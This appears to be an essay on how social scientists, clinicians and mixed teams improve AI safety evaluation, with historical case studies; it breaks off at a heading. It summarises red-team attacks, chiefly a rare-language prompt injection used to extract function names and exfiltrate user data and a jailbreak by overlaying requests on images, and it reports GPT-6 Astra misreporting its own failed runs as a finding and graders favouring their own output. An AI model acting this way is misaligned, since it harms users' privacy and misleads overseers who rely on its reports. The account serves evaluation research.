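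The concept covers everything anyone might mean by "demeaning", so the evaluators have to narrow it. They might choose three groups, such as women, people over 40 and disabled people, and then look through research in social psychology and sociolinguistics for patterns they could observe in a text, such as comparing a group to an animal, an object or a disease. The definition becomes a list of these patterns. To build the instrument, the evaluators have to decide who counts the patterns. Sociolinguists are good at spotting them, members of the groups can draw on their own experience, and online workers are cheap but need more training. All of them need written guidelines with examples. The score is the total count across a sample of the system's answers.

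At each stage somebody can check whether the result still matches the original concern. A colleague might notice that the list omits slurs. Disabled people might object that the list leaves out the habit of calling them "inspirational". An auditor might find a bug that drops one of the patterns from the total. The first two problems are mistakes in the definition, and testing the software would not reveal them.

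StereoSet, a widely used benchmark for stereotyping in language models, gives a general definition of a stereotype but does not specify what in a model's output would count as stereotyping. The online workers it relied on had to use their own ideas, for example about whether a true generalisation counts as a stereotype. It is therefore unclear what the scores measure, even though they look exact.

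Wallach and colleagues find a similar problem in tests of mathematical reasoning, where some scores rose and fell with how often particular numbers had appeared in the training data. Their argument is stronger for some tests than for others. It is fairly easy to observe whether a model took control of a simulated network, but whether it treated users fairly depends heavily on how fairness is defined. They also don't compare tests designed with and without social scientists, so they argue for the benefit of including them but don't measure it.

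### The institution around the model

Two clinics might use the same model to answer patients' questions, and the model might give dangerous advice once in every thousand answers. At one clinic, a nurse reads each answer before it goes out, while the other has cut the nurse's post to save money. A test of the model would give the same result for both clinics, but patients at the second would face a much greater risk.

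Lazar's *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* summarises the 2023 article in which he and Nelson opposed a narrowly technical approach to safety. They called for "sociotechnical" work, which treats a model as one part of a larger system that includes the people and institutions around it. In September 2024 Nelson, a former acting director of the White House's science office, helped moderate a meeting at which academics and campaigners advised the U.S. AI Safety Institute (Institute for Advanced Study, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders*, 2024). One participant said that safety was "not a model property" but depended on how a model interacts with people and its surroundings.

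Participants at the meeting recommended testing the settings in which people use models as well as the models themselves, and including anthropologists in that testing. One of their examples was a language that is rare in a model's training data. The model may miss nuances in the language, and people may be able to use that weakness to get around its safeguards. An ethnographer who works with speakers of the language might notice this weakness before an engineer would.

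AISI now has a Societal Resilience team, which monitors how people use advanced AI in different settings, partly with methods from the social sciences. The covert persuasion experiment by Velez and colleagues also supports the general claim, since the effect of much the same technology depended on how people were using it. But it was a randomised experiment and did not involve observing an institution. There is better evidence from outside AI that studying an organisation can change a judgment about safety. For example, a sociologist contributed to the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

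### Why there is so little of this research

If research on people is useful for AI safety, researchers in the field might be expected to do more of it. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Of those surveyed, 32 did mainly technical work, 26 studied AI together with its social setting, 25 worked on governance, and 10 on ethical or philosophical questions.

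Researchers in every discipline valued studies of people more than their current practice would suggest, but they disagreed about how useful such studies are. For four imagined risks, from the erosion of skills to human extinction, sociotechnical researchers rated studies of people as more useful than alternatives such as automated benchmarks. Technical researchers' preference was about two-fifths weaker, and they collaborated with other disciplines least often. Some doubts were about quality. One governance researcher called existing trials of people working with AI "really methodologically poorly designed". Other doubts came from unfamiliarity. Technical researchers rated uncertainty about methods as a barrier at 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.87 for sociotechnical researchers.

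On average across everyone surveyed, lack of time was the biggest barrier, followed by lack of money and lack of participants. One interviewee lost a grant and so couldn't run a planned study that would have cost about $300,000. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. Some junior researchers' supervisors discouraged them from working with human participants. Bo and colleagues also warn against "human-washing", where a team adds a few participants to make a study look valid.

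Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference on safe and ethical AI, and the interviewees were probably more interested in this kind of research than most of their peers. Technical researchers in general may therefore be more sceptical than the survey suggests. The survey also measures only what researchers think of these methods, not whether the methods produce better safety decisions.

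### Slow studies and old models

One objection is that by the time a study of people appears, it describes a model that hardly anyone still uses. Hackenburg and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, and OpenAI has since released several newer ones. Irving and Askell expected this problem in 2019 and answered that "the algorithms may change; humans will not".

That is mostly right about what such studies reveal about people. Velez and colleagues cite research going back to 1959 that found persuasion to be weaker in everyday life than in experiments. A new model may be more persuasive than the old ones, but people will probably still avoid political conversations and drift back towards their old opinions. However, people can change too, and if they start asking chatbots how to vote, the covert chatbot would have many more chances to persuade them.

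The studies can also be quick. Velez and colleagues enrolled their first participants in late June 2026 and finished their paper in November. That is too slow to inform a decision about releasing a particular model, but fast enough to inform the decision about the next model.

Carro and colleagues' results suggest caution about using AI models in place of human participants, which some researchers hope will save time. Debate made their human judges more accurate, but it helped only some of the AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though that fall could be due to chance. A researcher who had tested only the models might have drawn the wrong conclusion about people.

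### Technical fluency

Critics also doubt that social scientists know enough about AI to test it properly. Velez and colleagues built a full chatbot service with web search and voice, and tested their secret instructions on real conversations before the trial. They used AI tools to design and carry out the research, which suggests that programming is less of a barrier than it used to be.

However, Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's written instructions. They did not train the underlying model to be more persuasive, which they acknowledge can work and which a company could do. The small effect they found may therefore understate what a determined company could achieve, just as weak elicitation understates a model's other abilities. To learn how much more a company could achieve, they would have needed someone on the team who builds models.

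### When politics looks like expertise

A more serious worry is that people will bring political views into a safety body, presented as expertise. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, the venture capitalist Mike Solana objected to putting the survival of civilisation in the same category as the diversity of people in AI-generated pictures. He thought the confusion suited activists who were good at working bureaucracies. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) offers one reply, which is that AI safety includes preventing any harm from AI, and that people should judge each effort on its merits instead of ruling some out in advance.

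This reply explains why bias can count as a safety problem, but not how a body with a limited budget should choose between working on bias and working on biological weapons. Collins and Evans would place that choice in the political phase, so social scientists would have no special authority over it. Some advice to the American institute blurs the line between technical and political questions. Participants at the 2024 meeting suggested that evaluations could include people who work on surveillance and on the extraction of land, energy and minerals. These people may know a great deal about the AI industry, but whether a body that tests models should look into the industry's mining supply chain is a political question.

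Defining what to test also involves political choices. Wallach and colleagues accept that choosing three groups for a test of demeaning language gives other groups lower priority, and that a company might use the scores to censor text it should allow. Their framework puts such choices in writing, where people who disagree can find them, though it can't remove them. Benchmarks without a full written definition contain similar choices that are harder for critics to see.

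### What a trained engineer could do

Running a sound experiment on people takes contributory expertise in experimental design, but people can acquire it without a degree in social science. Most of Carro's colleagues work in computing departments or AI institutes, yet they showed each participant only one debate, so that earlier debates couldn't influence the verdict, and arranged for about half the judges to start with the wrong belief. AISI also seems to think that engineers can do much of this work. In its *Research Engineer* advertisement for work on the effects of AI on society, it asks for web development and a knowledge of machine learning, but lists experience of designing experiments as desirable.

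An engineer could probably learn to repeat an established design, such as measuring opinions before and after a conversation. Experience matters more when something goes wrong. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the covert chatbot had seen any mention of basic income, so Velez and colleagues added the economic news and suggested topics to all three groups' chatbots. Someone new to experiments could easily have added them to only one group, which would have made the comparison unfair.

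Measurement needs specialists when evaluators define the concept and when they check whether the scores make sense. Engineers can build and run the instrument in between. Wallach and colleagues say that anyone can use their framework without consulting a social scientist, though they advise against doing so when the stakes are high. An engineer who defined demeaning language from papers alone wouldn't know which of those papers sociolinguists trust, and Collins and Evans would expect this to lead to mistakes.

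Engineers are least able to replace social scientists in the study of institutions. Learning how a clinic uses a model, rather than how its managers say it does, may take months of watching and talking to staff. The researcher also needs interactional expertise, meaning enough knowledge of the clinic's work to follow what the staff are saying. A former nurse might start with more of this expertise than either a sociologist or an engineer. Because this work is slow, an evaluation body that wants timely results would have to place researchers in clinics before it knows which model the clinics will be using.

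## The case for mixed teams and go-betweens

During the development of MRI scanners, surgeons once mistook an artefact for a lesion. An engineer who knew the machine would have recognised the mark as false, caused by how people were using the scanner. It took someone who knew both physics and surgery to see how each side was reading the images and to work out procedures that corrected the problem.

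People who favour mixed teams expect similar trouble in AI evaluation. An engineer might think a model refused a question about a virus because of its safety training, when a virologist could see that the question made no sense. No single profession knows enough to catch every mistake like this. But hiring both kinds of people, as the EU's Code of Practice requires, doesn't ensure that they understand each other, and if they don't, the team may do little better than one profession alone.

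### How different fields cooperate

The historian of science Peter Galison called places where such groups work together "trading zones". The philosopher Thomas Kuhn had argued that scientists can't translate concepts from one framework into another. Galison pointed out that peoples with different languages and customs trade anyway. They agree on rules of exchange, even if they attach different meanings to the goods, and they may develop a simplified common language, or pidgin, which can grow into a full language. Physicists and engineers who worked on radar came to share terms such as "equivalent circuit", which the physicists understood through field theory and the engineers understood as an extension of their radio toolkit.

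Collins, Evans and Gorman (2017), in *Trading zones revisited*, accept this account for cases such as biochemistry, which grew out of a new language that combined parts of chemistry and biology, but they think it describes only one way to cooperate. More often the groups stay separate and share a small part of each other's world, such as an object both use or, through interactional expertise, the language of one group.

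A group can send an ambassador to spend time with another group and come back able to represent its thinking, so not everyone has to learn it. Physicists who hoped to detect gravitational waves needed astronomers to point telescopes at the source of any possible signal, so they sent some of their members to learn how astronomers think. In December 2016 a physicist could tell colleagues by email that the astronomers would rather receive too many alerts than too few.

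Experts can also move permanently. Some former astrophysicists joined the gravitational-wave project, learned its language and explained their old field to their new colleagues. Collins and colleagues count this as a form of referred expertise. The British institute's virologists are in a similar position, though they gradually lose touch with laboratory work after leaving it. An engineer whom the institute sent to work in a virology laboratory for a few months would be an ambassador, and could go back for a refresher.

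The remaining arrangements involve very little shared understanding. A contractor who installs a seismometer near a detector doesn't need to know what the detector is for. This works only if the customer can say exactly what is needed. Collins and Evans's group once hired a software firm to build a program for their imitation games, expecting it to adapt as it learned about the research. The firm did only what the contract specified and charged extra for changes, so the group hired a programmer, who became part of the team. Collins and Evans concluded that an organisation should bring expertise in-house when it can't fully specify in advance what it needs.

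This is a reason for AI bodies to be cautious about tests they buy from outside. A government can specify a set of chemistry questions, such as Scale AI's DualChem, fairly well, but it is much harder to specify in advance what a chemist should notice when a model gives an unexpected answer.

Collins and colleagues are most pessimistic about projects that bring many specialists together without trying to build a common understanding. Whoever manages such a project would need at least interactional expertise in every field involved to fit the contributions together. Funders tend to assume that the pieces will fit like a jigsaw, which Collins and colleagues think "hardly ever" happens. They give no example of such a project, and most of their evidence comes from gravitational-wave physics, so this is an opinion based on experience. Still, it suggests that a panel whose members each needed expertise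 in only one area, like the EU's, will depend heavily on a chair and staff who can follow every area.

### What red teams say about their members

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, mainly to look for security flaws. By October 2024 the team had tested more than 100 products and was increasingly looking for harmful content as well. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what the team learned.

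One of its attacks combined several skills. The testers wrote instructions in a language that is rare in training data to find the names of a product's internal functions. They then hid instructions that made the model write a script to run those functions and copy out users' private data. A security tester who worked only in English might not have found the function names, and a linguist might not have known what to do with them.

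The team found that simple attacks often worked as well as attacks that require calculations inside the model, and sometimes better. One model usually refused to help with illegal activities when testers typed the request, but often complied when they laid the same request over a picture. Another product was vulnerable because it used an outdated video-processing component. Red teams therefore seem to need model builders less than elicitation teams do, at least for finished products.

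Microsoft's red team calls in other specialists when it can't judge a model's output. Its automated graders can spot hate speech or explicit sexual content, but are less reliable on medicine, computer security and weapons. Bullwinkel and colleagues also want people from different cultures on red teams, although their one test of this had mixed results. They tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch as well as English, and found that safety training done only in English carried over surprisingly well. All four languages have plenty of written text, so results may differ for less widely written ones, and a translated test would still miss harms that only people from a particular culture would recognise.

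These lessons come from the team's own account of its work. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't say who took part in each operation or compare teams with and without specialists. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, are more critical of red teaming in general. They surveyed recent cases and the research literature and found it unclear what the term means or how the practice relates to its older form in computer security. In their view, treating red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". The shared term may itself be a trading-zone problem, because a security specialist and a policy official can both approve a plan for "red teaming" while imagining quite different exercises.

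Nobody appears to have given the same model to red teams with different mixes of expertise and compared what they found. The closest evidence from 2026 is indirect. Outside security specialists helped build and review AISI's Zero Energy network, but it still had a misconfigured router. Even a well-chosen mix of experts can make mistakes, and it isn't clear whether a different mix would have made fewer.

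### Staffing one test

Suppose an evaluation body wants to know whether a chatbot responds safely to people in mental distress. It has to make several decisions that need different kinds of expertise.

Testing how a chatbot responds to users in distress begins with choosing scenarios. Microsoft's red team has played a user who has lost a loved one, one who wants mental health advice and one who talks of self-harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) focuses on psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. In one example, a user complains that aircraft above the house are stealing their thoughts. A psychiatrist would recognise this as a possible symptom of psychosis, though the user presents it as fact. An engineer might have written a user who says they are having delusions, which would be much easier for the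 chatbot to handle. Choosing the scenarios therefore takes someone who has treated patients, and preferably also someone who has read how people talk to chatbots. Once clinicians have supplied good originals, a colleague who is fluent in clinical language but has not treated patients could write variations.

The body then has to test long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists these among the areas where the company's safeguards needed strengthening. OpenAI has also noted that signs of risk can be spread across many messages or buried in ordinary ones, so a test that sends one message and grades one reply may miss them. Engineers would have to build a simulated user, probably another model, and run it through hundreds of long exchanges. This test should leave the safeguards on, unlike a test of biological knowledge, because it measures how the product behaves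 in ordinary use.

This work needs contributory expertise in elicitation. The engineers also need a clinician to read some of the conversations, because a simulated patient may be too articulate or accept help too readily. The clinician must understand the simulator well enough to explain what is wrong in terms the engineers can act on. Interactional expertise would be enough for this, so the clinician doesn't need to know how to build the simulator.

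The next step is the rubric, the written standard for grading replies. OpenAI worked with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries on rubrics for complex conversations. Microsoft's team is writing its own guidelines with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The guidelines set out the information testers need to create a scenario, examples of acceptable and risky replies, and the possible harms in order of severity. Clinicians have to supply most of the content, but someone experienced in measurement should check that graders can apply the rubric. A good grasp of clinical language could be enough clinical knowledge for that person.

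Some parts of a rubric aren't clinical. OpenAI decided that a chatbot shouldn't tell users whether to break up with a boyfriend, but should help them think the question through. A therapist would probably agree, but many friends would give an answer. The choice depends partly on whether people want a chatbot to behave like a therapist or a friend, and clinicians have no special authority on that question.

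### How far clinicians agree

Grading is the decision with the best published evidence. OpenAI has a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists, more than 170 of whom helped with its work on mental health. Psychiatrists and psychologists in the network judged more than 1,800 replies from an updated GPT-5 and older models, in conversations OpenAI chose because they were difficult. The company also ran automated evaluations comparing the update with an earlier GPT-5.

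| Type of conversation | Replies judged by clinicians | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, according to clinicians | Automated score, earlier GPT-5 | Automated score, updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 677 | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 630 | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 507 | 42% | 50% | 97% |

The clinicians clearly preferred the updated model, but they agreed with each other about whether a reply was desirable only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Two people guessing at random would also agree fairly often, so Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the graders achieved. If chance alone would give 50 per cent agreement, two graders who agree 75 per cent of the time have a kappa of (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5, and OpenAI's range corresponds to values between 0.42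 and 0.54.

Two graders agree by chance more often when most replies are good. If each approved 80 per cent of replies, they would agree by chance 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and an observed agreement of 75 per cent would give a kappa of only about 0.22. OpenAI calls the reliability "fair" but doesn't publish the figures needed to calculate kappa.

Disagreement between clinicians limits what their grades can show. If every reply really is either acceptable or unacceptable, and clinicians are equally accurate and make mistakes independently, then two clinicians who agree 75 per cent of the time must each be right about 85 per cent of the time. With one clinician grading each reply, a perfect chatbot would fail on about 15 per cent of its replies. With the majority verdict of three clinicians, it would fail on about 6 per cent.

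The same errors would hide some of the improvement. If the true rate of bad replies fell from 40 to 20 per cent, clinicians with this accuracy would record a fall from about 43 to 29 per cent. They would report an improvement of a third instead of a half, so OpenAI's clinicians may have understated the change. But experts who disagree because they were trained in different traditions aren't making independent mistakes, so adding more graders of the same kind won't help. Asking them to explain their disagreements and then revising the rubric would be more useful. OpenAI also doesn't report whether the clinicians knew which model had written each reply, which could have biased them towards the new one.

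An evaluation body can use agreement rates to test whether interactional expertise is enough for grading. Suppose an engineer has worked with clinicians for a year. If the engineer agrees with individual clinicians about as often as the clinicians agree with each other on replies nobody has discussed beforehand, the body could let the engineer grade routine cases. Szymanski and colleagues studied a teaching chatbot whose developers took over grading from their experts without making this comparison.

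### Rare conversations and acceptable failures

Sampling is a job for a statistician because the relevant conversations are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so finding 500 of them by random sampling would mean reading about five million messages.

Even a good automated detector would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100 messages in a million are genuine cases, and that the detector catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 99 genuine cases and 9,999 ordinary messages, so only about one flag in a hundred would be correct. A real detector would probably also miss the subtlest cases, which are the ones the body most needs to see. The statistician needs only a modest understanding of psychiatry, provided that clinicians review some of the messages the detector did not flag.

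The body could avoid this problem by testing only difficult scenarios that it writes itself, as OpenAI does before releasing a model. But the resulting error rates don't measure how often the chatbot fails in ordinary use, as OpenAI acknowledges. A careless reader might multiply the 9 per cent failure rate on difficult suicide conversations by the number of suicidal users and get a meaningless figure.

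The last decision is how many bad replies to accept. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 per cent of weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Clinicians can estimate how much harm a bad reply might do to these people, and what might happen if the chatbot refused to talk to them, since some may have nobody else. Whether the benefit to those who get good replies justifies a given number of bad ones is a political question in Collins and Evans's sense, and former patients and bereaved families have as much claim to be heard on it as psychiatrists do. Whoever decides needs to know that the clinicians disagreed about roughly a quarter of the replies, so the grading is too inconsistent to support a threshold of, say, 2 per cent.

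One body could do all this with an engineer, a statistician and a few part-time clinicians. The hardest person to find would be a go-between, such as a clinical psychologist who has run experiments and spent a year or two with people who test models. Because such people are scarce, it is tempting to use a model as the go-between.

### Models as interactional experts

AI models can discuss surgery, virology and psychiatry without having practised any of them, which looks a lot like interactional expertise. Collins once suggested that this kind of fluency doesn't require a human body. In a 1996 review that Collins and Evans quote, he imagined a lion cub that could converse. If it grew up among people, it would learn to talk about chairs as they do, even though a lion's legs don't bend the right way to sit on one. But it would have to grow up in human society, which he thought computers couldn't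 do.

Collins still has doubts. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), he notes that chatbots produce fabrications as fluently as facts. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026), he and Thorne argue that models learn mostly from written text, while experts at the frontier of a science decide what to believe largely by talking in small, closed groups.

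Their main example is a 2014 study in which Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor who claimed that the standard detectors couldn't work. One respondent called the paper professionally done, but none of them planned to pursue it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, both the paper and the journal cited a small circle of people, and the paper read like a typical attack on relativity. Collins and Thorne think most of these judgments are tacit and that physicists learn to make them during their training.

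Another example is the TEA laser, whose builders Collins studied in the 1970s. The laser worked only if one electrical lead was short. People who had spent time with a working laser mounted a heavy component upside down above the machine, which kept the lead short, while people who followed the circuit diagram naturally put the component on the bench. The explanation appeared in print only later. Collins and Thorne accept that a model could in principle join a group of experts and learn from their talk. They think it would still lack the general training that physicists receive before they specialise, and they worry about who would control what it learned.

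Others think that models have learned more than this. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) rejects the view that models manipulate the form of language without understanding it. *Toward Cultural Interpretability* (2024) argues that conversation depends on culture as well as grammar, so a model that converses well must have fairly robust representations of the social side of language. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) draws on the philosopher Gareth Evans to take a middle position, in which models use language meaningfully but depend on human speakers to keep it going. Collins and Evans similarly describe people with only interactional expertise as parasitic on practitioners. These works are about language in general, though, and a model could understand ordinary conversation well without knowing which virologists to trust.

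Collins and Thorne's argument is strongest for knowledge that nobody has written down. Much of what people know about testing AI models passes between colleagues at companies and institutes, and a model trained on public text would not have learned it. An evaluation body could supply some of it by giving the model the body's meeting notes, messages and records of failed tests. The argument is weaker for judgments that people can put into words. Now that Collins has published the physicists' reasons for ignoring the paper, a model with a search tool could check most of them.

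Collins and Thorne also claim that models seem to get cleverer mainly because people write down more answers or correct the models by hand. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's Zero Energy test, in which models invented techniques to break into a network. Models' abilities have changed a great deal since Collins and Thorne wrote in 2025.

### How models do evaluators' work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI and tests models, has tried having models do its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe the first results, from October. Staff graded the models' work by the standards they apply to each other, and a score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. They did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on tasks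 that required judgment.

GPT-6 Astra made an error that is especially relevant to evaluation bodies. It ran a small experiment on other models and set their token budget too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. *More problems of large language models*, a follow-up to Collins's 2024 paper, lists failures of reflexivity among 13 kinds of model failure. Reflexivity here means examining one's own knowledge before making a claim, and a good go-between would need a lot of it.

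Epoch tested newer models in November. Hong's 2026 article *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reports that none of the six met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A body that chose an AI assistant by benchmark scores could therefore have missed this difference.

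Epoch's tasks come from one small organisation, whose employees were judging their own possible replacements. But the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* found a similar gap between talking about work and doing it in freelance projects such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges rated the best model's work as good as or better than a paid professional's on 15.8 per cent of projects, up from 2.5 per cent when the test first appeared. The rate is rising too fast to be a sound basis for long-term staffing.

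Both tests measure contributory expertise. A model that fails at running an experiment may still help by explaining a virologist's objection to an engineer, or by listing questions an adviser should ask. These uses are fairly safe because the people involved can check with each other. Relying on a model to decide whether a test was sound is much riskier. For example, GPT-6 Astra's mistake with the token budget would have misled anyone who trusted its report.

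### Models that judge other models

Evaluators already use models to grade other models, since no team can read every reply. But the grader may share the faults it is supposed to find. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same public text, so they could make the same mistakes about what helps a person in distress. In Epoch's November test, models also preferred their own work to better work by people. Having the same model grade a reply many times would not remove such a bias.

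OpenAI's work on distress is circular in another way. The company wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, then used them both to train the model and to measure its progress, so a model could get better at following the guides without becoming equally helpful to people. In conversations about psychosis and mania, the automated evaluations found that failures fell from 73 to 8 per cent, a drop of about 89 per cent, while clinicians found a drop of 39 per cent. The gap may not mean much, because the two evaluations compared the new model with different older ones, and disagreements among the clinicians would have hidden some of the improvement. But such a gap would also be expected if the model had learned the guides better than it had learned good care.

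Human experts have a milder form of the same problem. Psychiatrists trained in the same tradition may all approve a reply that psychologists from another tradition would reject. An evaluation body can deal with both cases by mixing in replies whose quality it already knows. For instance, it could take replies that several clinicians independently judged dangerous, hide them among the others, and see how many the AI grader catches. Clinicians should also regrade a random sample of the replies the grader passed, because reviewing only the replies it failed would not reveal the dangerous ones it missed.

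These checks matter less when evaluators can see directly whether a model succeeded, as when it takes control of a simulated network. They matter most for conversations with people in distress, because the real outcome is how the person fares over the following weeks, which evaluators will usually never learn.

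## Historical cases of outsiders changing a technical body's judgment

People who judge AI systems often never learn whether they were right. Some older disputes are more useful to study because an accident, an experiment or the opening of an archive later showed who was wrong. Seven of these disputes involved outsiders, meaning people without contributory expertise in the core field of the body whose judgment they questioned. For each, it helps to ask what the specialists believed, what the outsiders knew that the specialists didn't, how the outsiders got a hearing, and whether the body's judgment improved. Answering the last question takes evidence from sources other than the outsiders and their admirers, which is often scarce.

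### Hill farmers after Chernobyl

In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto British hills. Officials first said the effects would be negligible. But on 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and north Wales, and its scientists expected the ban to last three weeks.

The forecast was cautious, given its assumptions. *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026) reports that a lamb gets rid of half its caesium about every 12 days. The agriculture ministry had found lamb with 1,500 becquerels per kilogram (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second), and the limit was 1,000. A lamb at that level that ate no more caesium would fall below the limit in about a week, and to about 450 by the end of the ban.

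But the lambs kept taking in caesium, because it stays mobile in the acid peat of the hills and the grass kept absorbing it. The scientists had based their model on lowland clay, which binds caesium so that plants can't take it up. The Food Standards Agency's *Post-Chernobyl monitoring and controls survey reports* and *Ecological lessons from the Chernobyl accident*, a review from about 17 years later, give the same explanation, so the evidence for the mistake doesn't depend on the farmers. The restrictions, which at first covered about 9,800 farms, ended only in June 2012. The Independent (2012) counted 342 farms still under control by then.

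The farmers knew things about hill sheep farming that the scientists didn't. Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) describes a trial of bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium. Scientists spread it at different strengths on fenced plots and planned to compare the sheep that grazed there. The farmers warned that hill sheep, used to open land, would lose condition behind a fence and ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead, and later quietly abandoned the trial for that reason. Officials also advised farmers to keep their lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass, but this grass was so scarce that one farmer said it would be "reduced to a desert in days", harming the next year's lambs.

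An AI evaluator who took nurses off the ward to study how they use a chatbot would risk the same mistake. A nurse with no knowledge of machine learning could point this out before the study began.

But the farmers could not have corrected the three-week forecast, because they didn't know how caesium behaves in peat. Some ecologists later told Wynne's team that they had known and had told the government, but that the physical scientists who dominated official advice ignored them. People may misremember having been right, and Wynne calls the question of what the authorities already knew "extremely complex". If the ecologists' account is accurate, the expertise missing on the most important question was that of qualified scientists from a neighbouring field.

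Collins and Evans count the farmers as unrecognised contributory experts, crediting them with long experience of sheep on mildly radioactive grassland. That seems too generous, since the farmers asked the ministry for earlier measurements from the fell tops and never got any. The farmers were experts on sheep, grass and the lamb trade.

Many farmers also believed that the caesium came from Sellafield, the nuclear plant on the coast below the fells, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. The scientists said the ratio of caesium isotopes in the hills matched fresh fallout from Chernobyl. Caesium-134 decays much faster than caesium-137, so little of it remains in old material. Caesium from Sellafield would have about ten parts caesium-137 to one of caesium-134, and caesium from Chernobyl about two to one. The scientists later admitted that only about half the caesium came from Chernobyl and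 the rest from sources such as weapons tests and the 1957 fire, so the farmers were partly right. The farmers had reasoned mostly from decades of official secrecy about the fire, and from maps that showed the worst contamination close to the plant.

Relations improved over the following years. Farmers helped the teams that measured live sheep and discussed the results with them. Slaughterhouse checks on more than 11,000 carcasses in 1989 found none above the limit, which is good independent evidence that the live measurements worked. But the farmers' involvement did not end the controls. In 1997 scientists consulted farmers and others about alternatives, such as giving sheep a compound that stops them absorbing caesium. Those consulted rejected most of the alternatives, partly to protect the lamb's natural image. Nisbet, a radiation specialist who worked on that consultation, reports that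 participants in joint discussions in the first 20 years overwhelmingly favoured keeping the scheme.

The controls ended because specialists in radiation protection began estimating the dose to somebody who ate a lot of the lamb, rather than checking whether a sheep exceeded a fixed limit. The estimate was at most 0.21 millisieverts a year, against a reference level of 1. A few Welsh farmers still worried that lifting the controls would damage the reputation of their lamb. The farmers' knowledge could have prevented a useless experiment and some harmful advice, but it was little help in judging the risk to people who ate the meat.

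### AIDS activists and drug trials

In the 1980s, American researchers tested AIDS drugs in randomised trials with strict entry rules. They excluded people whose laboratory results fell outside a certain range, or who had taken certain other drugs, because a drug's effects are easier to see in a group of similar patients.

Activists knew how patients responded to these rules, as Epstein describes in *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (1995). Terry Sutton, who feared that an infection would blind him, couldn't join a trial because he had already taken another drug for it. His roommate was putting off treatment to stay eligible for a better trial later. Other patients lied to get into trials, or secretly took forbidden drugs during them. The strict rules were therefore making some of the data worse.

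Suppose a drug cuts deaths during a trial from 20 to 10 per cent. If 30 per cent of the comparison group secretly obtain the drug, that group's death rate falls to 17 per cent, and the researchers need nearly twice as many patients to detect the difference.

To make this argument to researchers, activists first had to learn their language. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film, stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary. Brenda Lein read a foot-high stack of papers on one drug about ten times before it began to make sense. The virologist Douglas Richman recalled that he would have punished a medical student for the errors in Harrington's first lecture, but he later considered Harrington a sophisticated and important contributor. Richman's account clearly describes someone acquiring interactional expertise.

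The activists needed more than knowledge to get a hearing. More than a thousand people demonstrated at the Food and Drug Administration in 1988, and again at the National Institutes of Health in 1990. Researchers needed patients to enrol in trials and follow the rules, and the activists could influence whether they did. The activists were also joining an existing argument about trial design. In 1983 the Yale professor Alvan Feinstein had contrasted "fastidious" trials, which use uniform groups to get clean answers, with "pragmatic" ones, which accept the mixed patients that doctors treat. Some biostatisticians already favoured the pragmatic approach, so the activists had allies with contributory expertise.

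AIDS activists won broader entry rules for drug trials, more varied groups of patients, permission for participants to take other medicines, and votes on the committees that oversaw the research. *AIDS and Objectivity*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes the conflicts over the drug AZT as having fundamentally changed how the Food and Drug Administration works.

All of this shows that the activists had influence, but Epstein (1996), in *Impure Science*, does not try to measure whether the trials gave better answers as a result. The biostatisticians' support is some independent evidence that they did, as is the fact that secret drug-taking distorts a trial's results. But several leading activists later moved back towards stricter trials because they wanted hard data on drugs whose benefits were in dispute, and other activists accused them of losing touch with patients.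 Epstein concludes that no party to the dispute had all the answers.

Collins and Evans use the case to show that outsiders with useful experience may not be heard until they acquire interactional expertise. But the best-informed activists became a new elite of mostly white, well-educated men. One activist later said that she had represented activists, not people with AIDS. A body that appoints a fluent patient representative should therefore check periodically that the representative still knows what other patients are doing.

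### Two space shuttles

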